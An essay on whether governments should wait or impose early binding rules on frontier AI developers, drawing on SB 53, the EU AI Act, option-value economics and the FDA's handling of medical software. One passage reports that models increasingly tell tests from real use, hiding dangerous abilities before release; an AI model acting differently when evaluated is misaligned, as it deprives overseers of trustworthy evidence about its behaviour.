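# Should regulators wait while AI is immature? Monitoring compared with early binding rules on frontier developers

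## What it means to wait, and what it means to bind early

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code and other content using patterns learned from large amounts of data. A small number of companies build the most capable systems, which change from month to month. Governments disagree about when to place legal duties on these companies. Some prefer to wait until the risks are clearer, gathering evidence and preparing their powers in the meantime. Others have already passed binding rules because they believe a technology is easiest to steer early in its development.

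Two events show the choice between binding law and voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), the law requires certain developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

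### Where a rule can sit

Older AI systems mostly did one job. A bank would train a model on past loans to predict which new borrowers would repay. Wang and Barocas (2025) explain in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* how generative systems differ. The developer trains a language model to fill in words missing from ordinary text, and the resulting model can do many things nobody specifically trained it to do. One model may sort job applications, draft a contract and write a children's story.

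A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability yet reached, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. A model can drop off the frontier without changing, as better ones appear, which is why the European Commission ties the risk of large-scale harm to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". Few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by a large international group of experts.

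Upstream rules, such as California's requirement for a pre-release report, apply to those who build a general model, before anyone adapts it to a particular use. Downstream rules apply to those who use AI in a particular setting, such as medicine or lending. *The three challenges of AI regulation*, a 2023 Brookings commentary, gives an example from New York City, where employers must tell job applicants when AI reviews their applications and must submit such systems to outside audits. If an employer there used a Californian frontier model to sort applications, the developer would be subject to California's rule and the employer to New York City's.

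Wang and Barocas prefer to regulate downstream. They argue that a general model's many uses share only technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power behind it. These features are easy to measure but are poor guides to harm, so rules based on them are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that regulating the technology itself becomes particularly important because nobody can say how far general models will reach.

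Much depends on the type of harm. Unfair hiring happens at an employer, which a regulator can find. Bengio and colleagues point out that a fault in a widely used model spreads to every product that relies on it. Someone who uses a model to plan a cyberattack is very unlikely to commission an audit first.

The dispute over waiting is mostly about upstream rules. A rule is binding if breaking it brings a penalty, an order or liability. The monitoring stance, roughly "watch and be prepared to act", means gathering evidence and preparing powers while putting off binding upstream rules. Early binding rules are legal duties that a legislature places on frontier developers before the risks, and the methods of testing for them, are settled. A government that takes the monitoring stance can still fully enforce downstream law. Brookings quotes with approval a remark by Lina Khan, then head of the US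 Federal Trade Commission, that "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

### Four senses of "immature"

The usual reason for waiting is that AI is immature, meaning that the field is not yet settled. But the technology, the market, the science of AI's risks and the regulator can mature at different times. A minister who calls AI too immature to regulate may mean any of these, and each meaning leads to a different policy.

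Some governments use training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), to decide which developers have legal duties. Developers have since made large gains by letting models calculate for longer when in use, and Bengio and colleagues note that a threshold based on training alone may miss those gains. This is a good reason to keep technical detail out of statutes or to let an agency revise the numbers, but a weaker reason to have no statute, since a legislature can also define duties by results. There is also no guarantee that the technology will stop changing later.

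Binding rules could also harm competition while the market is still unsettled. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center observes that scarce chips, large data needs and high computing costs have concentrated the means of building top models in a few private companies. It also thinks that open models, which outsiders can obtain and adapt, might produce more competition than there has ever been in search engines or social media. A rule with high fixed costs could unintentionally favour the large companies. Brookings makes this point about licences, which it compares to a moat protecting those who already hold one. A government concerned about competition should therefore be wary of licensing and should spare small entrants these costs. Waiting may not help, because the market could also become uncompetitive in the meantime.

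The weakness of the science is the most serious difficulty for both waiting and binding early. In mature safety-critical industries, a system often has to meet a numerical threshold of reliability. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give such assurances about AI, and that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. In one study they describe, researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models did. A law that set a pass mark on those benchmarks would have allowed the warm models.

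Weak testing science is a reason not to write a fixed safety standard now. But a test too weak to show that a model is dangerous also cannot establish that it is safe. The science is weak partly because it lacks evidence from real deployments. Incident reports and disclosure would supply some of that evidence, so the weakness of the science is a poor argument against rules meant to collect it.

The regulator may be the immature party. Developers know what data they used, which safety problems came up in training and how a model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. They also have internal systems more capable than anything on sale. Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google, said in 2023 that nobody in government could get AI oversight right, and he concluded that the companies should set reasonable boundaries themselves. Brookings, which reports the remark,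 shared the concern about expertise but wanted an agency focused on AI. Schmidt's conclusion does not follow from his premise. Waiting will not by itself train inspectors or open companies' files. Funding can train inspectors, but where companies decline to share their files, a law is needed to make them.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The argument over timing is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what he called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, when it can still be controlled, nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

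*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, explains why a society loses its ability to control a technology as it learns what to control. A young technology is still changing, and its effects show only after companies have built it into products and people have adjusted their behaviour around them. The same process creates groups with an interest in keeping the technology as it is. This is entrenchment, the process by which a technology or company becomes hard to change or displace.

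The pacing problem adds to the difficulty. The law professor Gary Marchant said in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

Advocates of waiting can cite the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, and advocates of early rules the second. Bengio and colleagues combine both in what they call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective measures, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Laws, like technologies, acquire supporters, including auditors, compliance departments and companies that have already paid to comply and want their rivals to pay too, so a bad rule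 can be about as hard to remove as a bad technology.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite it far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, which is largely about how to decide well in ignorance. He advised societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer options with low fixed costs, and to favour decisions whose errors come to light quickly and are inexpensive to correct. He called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision its control cost. This test applies to a decision to wait as much as to a decision to regulate. A reporting duty that a legislature can easily repeal has a low control cost. So does a short delay, as long as nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. The case for waiting depends heavily on option value, which is what a government gains by keeping a choice open until it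 knows more.

The dilemma is also more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* separates knowledge of a risk from the capacity to control it, and finds cases where strength in one made up for weakness in the other. Civil nuclear power was Collingridge's leading example of an unmanageable technology. Its worst accidents are rare and have complex causes, so knowledge of the risk accumulates slowly. But there are few reactors, competent organisations run them, and there is no significant political opposition to strict safety controls as such. According to the article, these conditions made nuclear power one of the successes of risk management, though waste disposal and the diversion of material to weapons remain unresolved.

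The same article, which predates today's frontier models, puts artificial intelligence among the "weakly defined technologies", where one name covers so many activities that the technology is harder to understand and control. This still seems right for AI as a whole, but training frontier models looks rather different. It takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and the staff of a few large companies, so in this respect it resembles a reactor more than a smartphone. However, AI lacks the political agreement that helped nuclear safety, and control drops sharply if a developer releases a model openly. Once such a model is "out the door", as the Stanford Cyber Policy Center puts it, companies and governments can do little about its effects, so the late stage of Collingridge's dilemma can begin on the day of release.

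### Four positions

A government can also pass a disclosure law, which falls between monitoring and safety rules. Such a law is binding and requires developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents, but it doesn't set a safety standard that models must meet. California's SB 53 is one example, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law's duties as disclosure and transparency requirements.

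The European Union's AI Act, whose rules for developers of general models began to apply in 2025, goes further. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can request a developer's documentation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Commission's AI Office can request access to a model, including its source code, and that developers who refuse face fines. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can also request that a developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

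In the table below, "the forecast" is the government's expectation of how serious the risks are and how soon they will arrive.

| | Doing nothing | Monitoring stance | Disclosure law | Early binding safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries duties | Nobody, beyond general law | The state takes on the work of watching and preparing; developers help if they choose | Frontier developers must publish and report | Frontier developers must also assess and reduce risks |
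| What the state learns | Whatever courts, journalists and researchers turn up | The same, plus its own tests and what developers volunteer | Safety practices and incidents, whether or not developers wish to share them | The same, plus documents and access to models on request |
| What it can stop | Conduct that other laws already forbid | The same, until the legislature turns prepared powers into law | Failures to disclose, but not a dangerous release | The supply of a model that poses a serious risk |
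| What happens if the forecast was wrong | If serious harm comes, the state has neither evidence nor powers | If harm comes early, the state has evidence but may act too late; if risks stay small, it has lost little | If harm comes early, the state has some warning and no brake; if risks stay small, developers have done needless paperwork | If risks prove small or different, developers have borne needless costs and the state has a faulty standard to undo |

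The disclosure column shows why waiting and binding can overlap. SB 53 binds frontier developers, so a state that passes such a law has, strictly speaking, left the monitoring stance. But the law compels developers to disclose information that a government needs to follow developments while it waits. Some safety rules also supply such information. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to track and report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* presents this duty as valuable because it keeps regulators informed. The White House accord of 2026, by contrast, covers how companies conduct themselves, through internal controls, audits and board oversight, but does not bind them.

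## The argument that waiting has value

The first argument for waiting is that an early rule can go wrong. It may guard against a danger that never arrives, cost more than the harm it prevents, stay in force long after the reason for it has gone, or burden small companies more than large ones. Economists add a more general argument that applies even to a well-drafted rule. Delay has value when a decision is hard to reverse and better information is on its way.

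### How an early rule can go wrong

Howell, who researches technology regulation, fears that AI rules will create a false sense of safety when nobody yet knows what the models can do. In an interview in *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), she compares them to an early motoring rule that required a man with a flag to walk in front of the car. She argues that lawmakers were thinking of runaway horses, although an engine is easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians also learned to watch for the man instead of judging the car, so they were unprepared for fast traffic once he had gone.

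Drafters of AI laws have already struggled to keep up with the technology. Leicht's *A Moving Target* describes how drafters repeatedly designed the European Union's AI Act around the current technical approach, which developers soon left behind. Leicht thinks regulators would have struggled within a year to classify frontier models under SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that never became law, because it relied on thresholds of training compute. An agency could revise those thresholds, but it can't as easily fix a law that covers the wrong activity.

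Compliance also takes money and time. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, criticises two state bills in The Dispatch's *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?* (2025). He quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball on the Texas bill, which would have made companies update several long documents whenever they substantially modified a system. Ball reckoned this would mean updates almost every month for a frontier language model. But the bill applied to AI developers, distributors and users of any size, so it is weak evidence of how burdensome a narrow law for a few frontier developers would be.

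A rule can also hold back benefits. Brian Williamson, a technology policy consultant writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, points out that regulators waited for steam and electricity to present specific dangers, such as those of the railways, and then regulated those. Meanwhile, the new technologies raised incomes and life expectancy. His point is fair for local, visible harms that engineers can correct in the next design, but it is less reassuring for a harm that is large the first time it occurs.

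Rules also tend to stay in place after the reasons for them are gone. In *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions*, a 2023 Center for Growth and Opportunity comment to the US budget office, Rinehart cites an estimate by Deloitte that 67.4% of US regulations had never been updated. Some of those rules may still be working. In *The negative feedback loop that could "doom" AI*, Pethokoukis gives the stronger example of the National Environmental Policy Act, the US environmental review law that took effect in 1970. He thinks its drag on the economy was obvious almost from the beginning, yet little changed for decades.

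Like Brookings, Howell worries that rules can protect large companies, because only they may be able to afford to comply. Rinehart more charitably suggests that big companies sometimes ask for regulation to reduce their own legal risk, since one federal law costs them less than many state laws and lawsuits. If he is right, waiting has a downside for companies too, because they must plan without knowing which rules will come.

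### Options on land, factories and laws

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, uses an idea from finance to connect these concerns. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A company that owns a vacant site can build now or wait to see whether demand appears, and the ability to wait is worth money. Rinehart argues that regulators hold a similar option. They can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more, so anyone assessing a new rule should also count the flexibility regulators would lose by adopting it.

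While regulators wait, Rinehart would rely on existing law, including consumer protection, product recall powers and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents. For existential risks, he says, "detection is more important than prevention". That holds only if someone still has the time and power to respond after detection. The analogy also has a gap, because a regulator can hold authority in reserve only if a legislature has granted it, and Rinehart argues against passing AI bills. Keeping options open can support a more active policy, as in LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock. Bullock (2026) rejects both a purely hands-off approach and heavy restrictions that stay in place until developers prove their systems safe.

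The idea appeared in environmental economics before it entered debates about technology, and goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out a simple version. A planner must decide whether to develop a tract of land immediately or preserve it for now. Development is permanent, and the planner will learn its true benefits and costs only in the next period. A planner who decides everything today by averaging over the possible outcomes undervalues preservation, because preserved land can still be developed later if development proves worthwhile.

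If B(build) and B(keep) stand for the benefits in the second period, the option value is

E[max{B(build), B(keep)}] − max{E[B(build)], E[B(keep)]}

where E means the expected value. The first term is what the planner expects from choosing after the facts are in. The second is the best the planner can expect from choosing now. The difference is never negative, because information can't make a planner who is free to ignore it worse off. Economists often call it quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

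Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm can sink money into a factory today, or wait a year and build only if the price of its product has risen. Fisher shows that this model and the one about land are formally equivalent, and that in both models waiting has option value only if the decision-maker learns by waiting.

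Waiting can have a positive option value without being the best choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed otherwise. Irreversibility reduces an action's benefits, but the planner still weighs those benefits against the costs. Rinehart accepted the same point in his 2023 comment.

In the original example, development was the irreversible act, so option value gave the developer a reason to wait. Rinehart applies the argument to the legislature, treating the new rule as the irreversible act. Either application can be correct. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, describes two kinds of irreversibility that ordinary cost-benefit analysis tends to ignore. A power company that buys equipment to clean its smoke cannot recover the whole cost, which favours waiting, but an ecosystem destroyed by pollution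 cannot be restored, which favours acting early.

### A worked example

Suppose a legislature is deciding whether to impose a binding rule on frontier developers, and there are only two periods. The risk is serious with probability 0.3. Without a rule, a serious risk causes harm of 100 in each period. A rule prevents all the harm and costs 20 a period. After the first period, everyone knows whether the risk is serious.

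A rule that the legislature can never repeal costs 20 in each of two periods, or 40 in total. If the legislature waits, it accepts expected harm of 0.3 × 100 = 30 in the first period. It then adopts the rule only if the risk proves serious, which adds an expected cost of 0.3 × 20 = 6 and brings the total expected loss to 36. Never acting leads to expected harm of 30 in each period, or 60 in total, so waiting has the lowest expected loss of the three options.

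The advantage comes entirely from the second period. Without new information, a legislature that had waited would still put the risk at 0.3 and would adopt the rule at a cost of 20, because the expected harm without it is 30. With the information, its expected cost is only 6. The difference of 14 is the option value, which equals 0.7 × 20, the expected saving from not adopting the rule when the risk turns out not to be serious. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", because the value of waiting comes from the outcomes in which the harm turns out to be small.

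Waiting is better by only 4, so small changes in the assumptions could change the result. If the probability of serious risk were above one-third, the irrevocable rule would be better than waiting. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the other numbers as they were.

| Assumption and choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: irrevocable rule now | 20 | 20 | 40 |
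| Original: wait | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 36 |
| Original: never act | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 60 |
| The legislature can repeal the rule: act now | 20 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 26 |
| Delay halves the rule's effect: wait | 30 | 0.3 × (20 + 50) = 21 | 51 |
| Monitoring reveals the truth half the time: wait, then act if in doubt | 30 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 20 = 13 | 43 |
| The same, but the regulator does not act if in doubt | 30 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 30 = 18 | 48 |

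**Repeal.** If the legislature can drop an unnecessary rule, acting now costs 26, which is 10 less than waiting. The second period costs 6 either way, so the difference comes from the first, when the rule costs 20 and going without it costs 30. If the legislature would repeal an unnecessary rule only with probability r, acting now costs 26 + 14 × (1 − r), which is less than the 36 for waiting whenever r is above about 29%. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, should raise that probability but doesn't guarantee that the rule will end. Rinehart notes that the USA Patriot Act of 2001 was due to expire in 2005 and that Congress has extended it several times.

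Pindyck found a similar reversal in a pollution example where the government could act at once or wait ten years. The policy cost $2 billion, none of it recoverable. Acting at once had an expected net benefit of $500 million, which would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting was better by $87 million. If the government could recover 90% of the cost by reversing the policy, acting at once was better by $98 million. Acting at once was also better, by $162 million, if the cost was unrecoverable but the pollution lasted longer, disappearing at 1% a year instead of 2%.

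**A late rule may work less well.** By the second period, entrenchment or an open release may have made the technology harder to control. If a late rule then prevents only half the harm, a serious risk costs 20 for the rule and 50 for the remaining harm. The late rule is still worth having, but waiting costs 51 in this case. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares this with a pandemic. Border closures work far better before a disease has spread, so the case for a strong measure can weaken even as the evidence for it improves.

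If monitoring reveals the truth only half the time, the legislature will often know no more in the second period than it did before. It should then adopt the rule, because the rule's cost of 20 is less than the expected harm of 30. Under this policy, the expected cost of waiting is 43. Treating missing evidence as a reason not to act raises it to 48. Courts can encourage this mistake. Lee (2013), in *An Options Approach to Agency Rulemaking*, describes a 2011 US appeals court ruling against the Securities and Exchange Commission. Lee writes that under the standard the court applied, many potentially efficient rules might fail because agencies lack hard data to refute speculative objections.

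Each of these changes alone makes acting now the better choice. A further change, the one Howell and Leicht have in mind, strengthens the case for waiting. Suppose an early rule is badly targeted and prevents only half the harm, while a later one would prevent all of it. Even if the legislature can replace the early rule, acting now costs 20 + 15 in the first period and 6 in the second, or 41, against 36 for waiting. With these numbers, a replaceable early rule is worth adopting only if it prevents more than two-thirds of the harm. Uncertainty about what a rule should require is therefore a better reason to wait than uncertainty about whether the risk is serious.

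The example leaves out catastrophic harm because it assumes that society can absorb a bad first period and correct its mistake in the second. If a serious risk caused harm of 1,000 a period instead of 100, the loss from waiting would be 306, while the loss from the irrevocable rule would still be 40. A two-period calculation could not represent a disaster that left nobody able to correct the mistake.

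It also assumes that the truth will become known whether or not there is a rule, but some rules help produce that information. Spitzer and Talley (2014), in *On Experimentation and Real Options in Financial Regulation*, study rules that a regulator adopts provisionally and can later abandon, and find no principled basis for courts to dismiss such experiments. A duty to report incidents could be a rule of this kind. Other rules hide information. If a ban prevents all harm, for example, nobody learns whether there would have been any. If the truth became known only when no rule was in force, the legislature would keep the rule out of caution, and acting now would cost 40 again even though the legislature could repeal the rule.

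### Learning from use or from tests

The two best-known economic models of how fast society should adopt AI differ on where this information comes from. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that a planner learns about harm only by letting people use the technology. The model again has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period, and if AI is harmful it also causes damage d, which is larger than b. The planner thinks AI is harmful with probability μ. The chance of discovering a real harm in the first period equals the rate of adoption, so the planner is certain to discover it under full adoption and cannot discover it without any adoption.

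If the planner can reverse adoption, full adoption in the first period has an expected value of

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

where δ is the weight the planner gives to the second period. The first part, b − μd, is the expected result of the first period. The rest is the benefit of carrying on if AI proves safe. If AI proves harmful, the planner withdraws it and the second period is worth zero.

Suppose b is 10, d is 40, μ is 0.3 and both periods count equally. The planner expects to lose 2 in the first period but has a 70% chance of gaining 10 in the second, so full adoption is worth 5. Staying out is worth nothing, because the planner learns nothing by waiting. Learning therefore favours faster adoption. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption has an expected loss of 2 in each period, because the planner cannot withdraw after bad news. Gans concludes that irreversibility should make an optimistic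 planner more cautious, while a pessimistic one may still allow some adoption to learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) reach a more cautious result in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The new technology may cause a disaster, and if it does, some of the sectors using it won't be able to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so society should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as it grows more confident.

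Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming a 20% chance that a new technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology then cannot return to the old one, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster reduce the 20% chance to about 8%. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows at 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60, because in the model a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. The inputs are illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution in interpreting the results.

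The two models differ mainly in what they assume about learning. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, information arrives with time, however many sectors use the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity, and defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. If Gans's example included a perfect laboratory, waiting would become better than adopting at once. The planner could wait one period and adopt only if AI is safe, which is worth 7, while adopting at once is still worth 5. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help society learn, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors.

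Fisher and Hanemann drew the same distinction in 1985. Somebody has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, but biologists can find out whether a forest contains medicinal plants without cutting it down. Fisher and Hanemann thought the second situation was more common in environmental decisions, but regarded this as an empirical question.

Frontier AI presents both situations. Gans points out that laboratory tests cannot show how students or social media users will change their behaviour. Models also tend to behave differently under test, which is another reason to learn from real use. But a developer can test before release whether a model helps with cyberattacks, and society should not wait for the attacks to find out. Reversibility varies too, because a developer can withdraw some models but nobody can recall one that has been openly released. Gans's argument is therefore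 most persuasive for everyday uses of a model that the developer can withdraw, and Acemoglu and Lensman's argument is most persuasive for the open release of a model with dangerous abilities.

Both papers are about delaying adoption, not regulation. Acemoglu and Lensman expect companies to adopt too quickly because companies bear only part of the damage. Slower adoption therefore requires the government to act early, for example by taxing use or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Gans's model gives more support to monitoring, but he also wants governments to invest in ways to limit harm quickly once they find it.

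*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning in a model where a company learns both by expanding a technology and by letting time pass. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may care too little about harm to others or stand to gain too much from success. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may expand the technology in each period and which the regulator changes as information arrives. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the limit later. Such a cap would be a binding rule from the start, and the regulator would have to measure how far each company had expanded the technology to enforce it.

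## Two earlier technologies: medical software and gene splicing

In economic models of delay, a regulator learns while it waits and then acts on what it has learned. Real regulators may do neither. Medical software and gene splicing offer some evidence, because enough time has passed to see how their regulation turned out. That is not yet true of AI, or even of social media, the more familiar warning against waiting. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medicines and medical devices, first responded to medical software with informal guidance and struggled for decades to go further. Regulation of gene splicing took the opposite course. Biologists halted some of their own experiments in 1974, and two years later the US government set strict conditions, which it relaxed once the work had proved generally safe.

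### The case for warnings

An agency that isn't ready to write a rule can still tell companies what it expects of them. The law professor Tim Wu defended this practice in *Agency Threats* (2011). He used "threat" to mean a warning letter, official speech, private meeting or something similar that puts a company on notice about what it is doing or plans to do. He thought threats made the most sense when an industry was changing quickly and the facts were unclear.

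Jerry Brito's hostile reply, *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014), quotes Wu's reasoning at length. Wu argues that an agency that writes a rule too soon must "make law likely to last a long time based on poorly developed facts", and that court challenges then prolong the uncertainty. If the agency does nothing, he argues, it gives up public influence over the industry in what may be its formative years. He considers a threat less burdensome than a rule and easier to change. He found threats much harder to justify in settled industries, where the facts are clearer.

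One of his examples comes from the early years of broadband. In a 2004 speech, Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including users' freedom to reach the applications they wanted. Although the FCC had made no such rule, it investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls, and the company paid $15,000 to end the investigation.

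Brito thinks Wu overlooks other options. An agency short of facts can open an inquiry or hold workshops, and it can begin writing a rule and stop if the facts don't support one. He also objects to giving officials power that no predictable procedure restrains. The FCC later acted against Comcast, a much larger company, to enforce a policy based on Powell's freedoms, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the agency had no jurisdiction. A warning loses its force once companies learn that the agency can't carry it out. *Ruling by bullying* (2026) describes threats of regulation as a way to draw on the state's power while aiming at "keeping it dormant". Monitoring relies on power in a similar way, so it has the same weakness if the regulator turns out to lack that power.

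Nathan Cortez, another law professor, is more concerned about relying on threats for long. In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014), he accepts that they can serve as a short step towards binding rules. But he argues that over a longer period they can become a weak default, and that it usually takes a tragedy or another massive failure to revive interest in regulation. His main example is the FDA's handling of medical software.

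### Medical software

A 1976 law let manufacturers sell many medical devices in the US after showing that they were substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation, entered the market this way. It was the first such machine to rely mainly on software for control, and its manufacturer had removed the hardware safeguards of earlier versions. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

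Cortez tells the story in a companion article, *The Mobile Health Revolution?* (2014). Some patients received up to 100 times the prescribed dose. Typing too fast could trigger a fault, and the screen displayed messages such as "MALFUNCTION 54" that the manual didn't explain. Operators saw so many errors each day that they stopped paying attention to them. The manufacturer's first safety review had not covered the software.

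The table sets out what the FDA knew at each stage and how it responded, following Cortez and the agency's own notices.

| Date | What the FDA could see | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–1987 | Overdoses from the Therac-25 | Required the manufacturer to make corrections, which it completed only after a recall two years later |
| 1986–1989 | Software spreading through medical devices | Promised the "least regulation" consistent with public health and safety; published a draft policy in September 1987 and revised it in November 1989, but never made it final |
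| 1996 | A study of recalls from fiscal years 1983 to 1991, which traced over 90% of software-related failures to design errors | Issued a binding quality rule for devices that left manufacturers considerable freedom over how to comply |
| 2005 | Software products that had become too varied and complex for the draft policy | Withdrew the draft without a general replacement |
| 2010–2011 | Voluntary reports of 260 malfunctions, 44 injuries and six deaths related to health information technology | Issued a binding rule for low-risk systems that store, transfer or display data, and draft guidance on mobile medical apps |

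Under the draft policy's principle of "competent human intervention", the FDA would leave software alone if a clinician had time to check its output before it affected a patient. A program that recommended a dose well in advance would be exempt, while one that told a nurse to inject immediately would concern the agency more. This approach depends on clinicians actually checking. Cortez cites research showing that people trust automated systems even when they suspect a fault, and the Therac-25 operators had already shown how easily people get used to warnings.

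The study of recalls found that most of the design errors came from a failure to validate software, which means confirming that it does its job, before routine production. The FDA therefore knew about a common and preventable cause of failure, and the 1996 rule addressed it. But the agency still used non-binding guidance to explain what the rule meant for software. In 1996 it also announced a new draft, *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices Containing Software*, to replace a 1991 draft.

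The FDA writes in *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) that it withdrew the draft in 2005 because medical software had multiplied and grown more complex since 1989, and the draft no longer covered all the issues. The withdrawal left industry "somewhat in the dark", according to the law firm Fish & Richardson's *New FDA Draft Guidance Sheds Light On Regulation of 'Mobile Medical Apps'*. Cortez writes that lawyers kept advising clients from the withdrawn draft because they had nothing else as concrete.

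Wu would have agencies rely on threats while an industry is changing and use formal rules once it settles. His argument doesn't account for an industry like medical software, which never settled. The FDA treated the continued change as a reason to withdraw its general policy. An agency that follows Wu's advice therefore also needs a deadline for deciding.

Wu has a partial defence, because his definition of a threat excludes policy guidelines. In much of its draft, the FDA told companies which products it would leave alone, which is closer to reassurance than to a threat. Cortez thinks the FDA's approach fits Wu's framework "strikingly well", but it seems a better example of how informal policy can linger than of how well actual threats work.

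The evidence that the policy led to deaths is suggestive but incomplete. Cortez relies on a *New York Times* investigation that found 621 radiation mistakes in New York State between 2001 and 2008. In one Manhattan hospital, software crashed repeatedly and lost the settings that shaped the radiation beam. The machine then gave a man with tongue cancer fatal overdoses on three consecutive days. In a Brooklyn hospital, staff overdosed a woman with breast cancer in 27 sessions while the screen correctly warned that part of the equipment was out of place. Stricter software rules might well have prevented the first accident. They would have done less to prevent the second unless they also covered how to design warnings that tired people notice. A full assessment would also have to include the patients who benefited from software that stricter review would have delayed.

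Cortez has a clearer example in the clocks on medical devices. A researcher checked 1,700 devices in four leading hospitals and found that the average clock was 24 minutes wrong, which matters when staff time drug doses. A standard way to synchronise clocks had existed since 1985, and mobile phones used it, but the FDA had never required it for medical devices. The problem was easy to see and the remedy was well known, so scientific uncertainty can't explain the delay.

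Computer scientists were making the same complaint at the time. In *Trustworthy Medical Device Software*, Fu drew on 537 FDA recalls attributed to software and wrote that such devices were still injuring and killing patients in preventable ways. In the Los Angeles Times' *Medical device software criticized as under-regulated* (2011), another critic, Pfleeger, said it was "much easier to write the code for a device than to test it". An FDA adviser replied, more than two decades after the first draft policy, that the agency wanted to do the right thing and understood that the technology was growing.

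The FDA did, however, classify dozens of types of device that contain software, and companies had to meet the requirements for each. *Coverage of FDA's AI/ML Medical Devices Workshop* (2021), a history by the law firm Mintz, criticizes the agency for judging software by rules designed for hardware. A manufacturer may need new clearance for each significant change, which suits a machine that engineers redesign every few years but not a program that they update constantly. Without rules written for software, the FDA could scrutinize a company's code too little and still require too much paperwork for updates.

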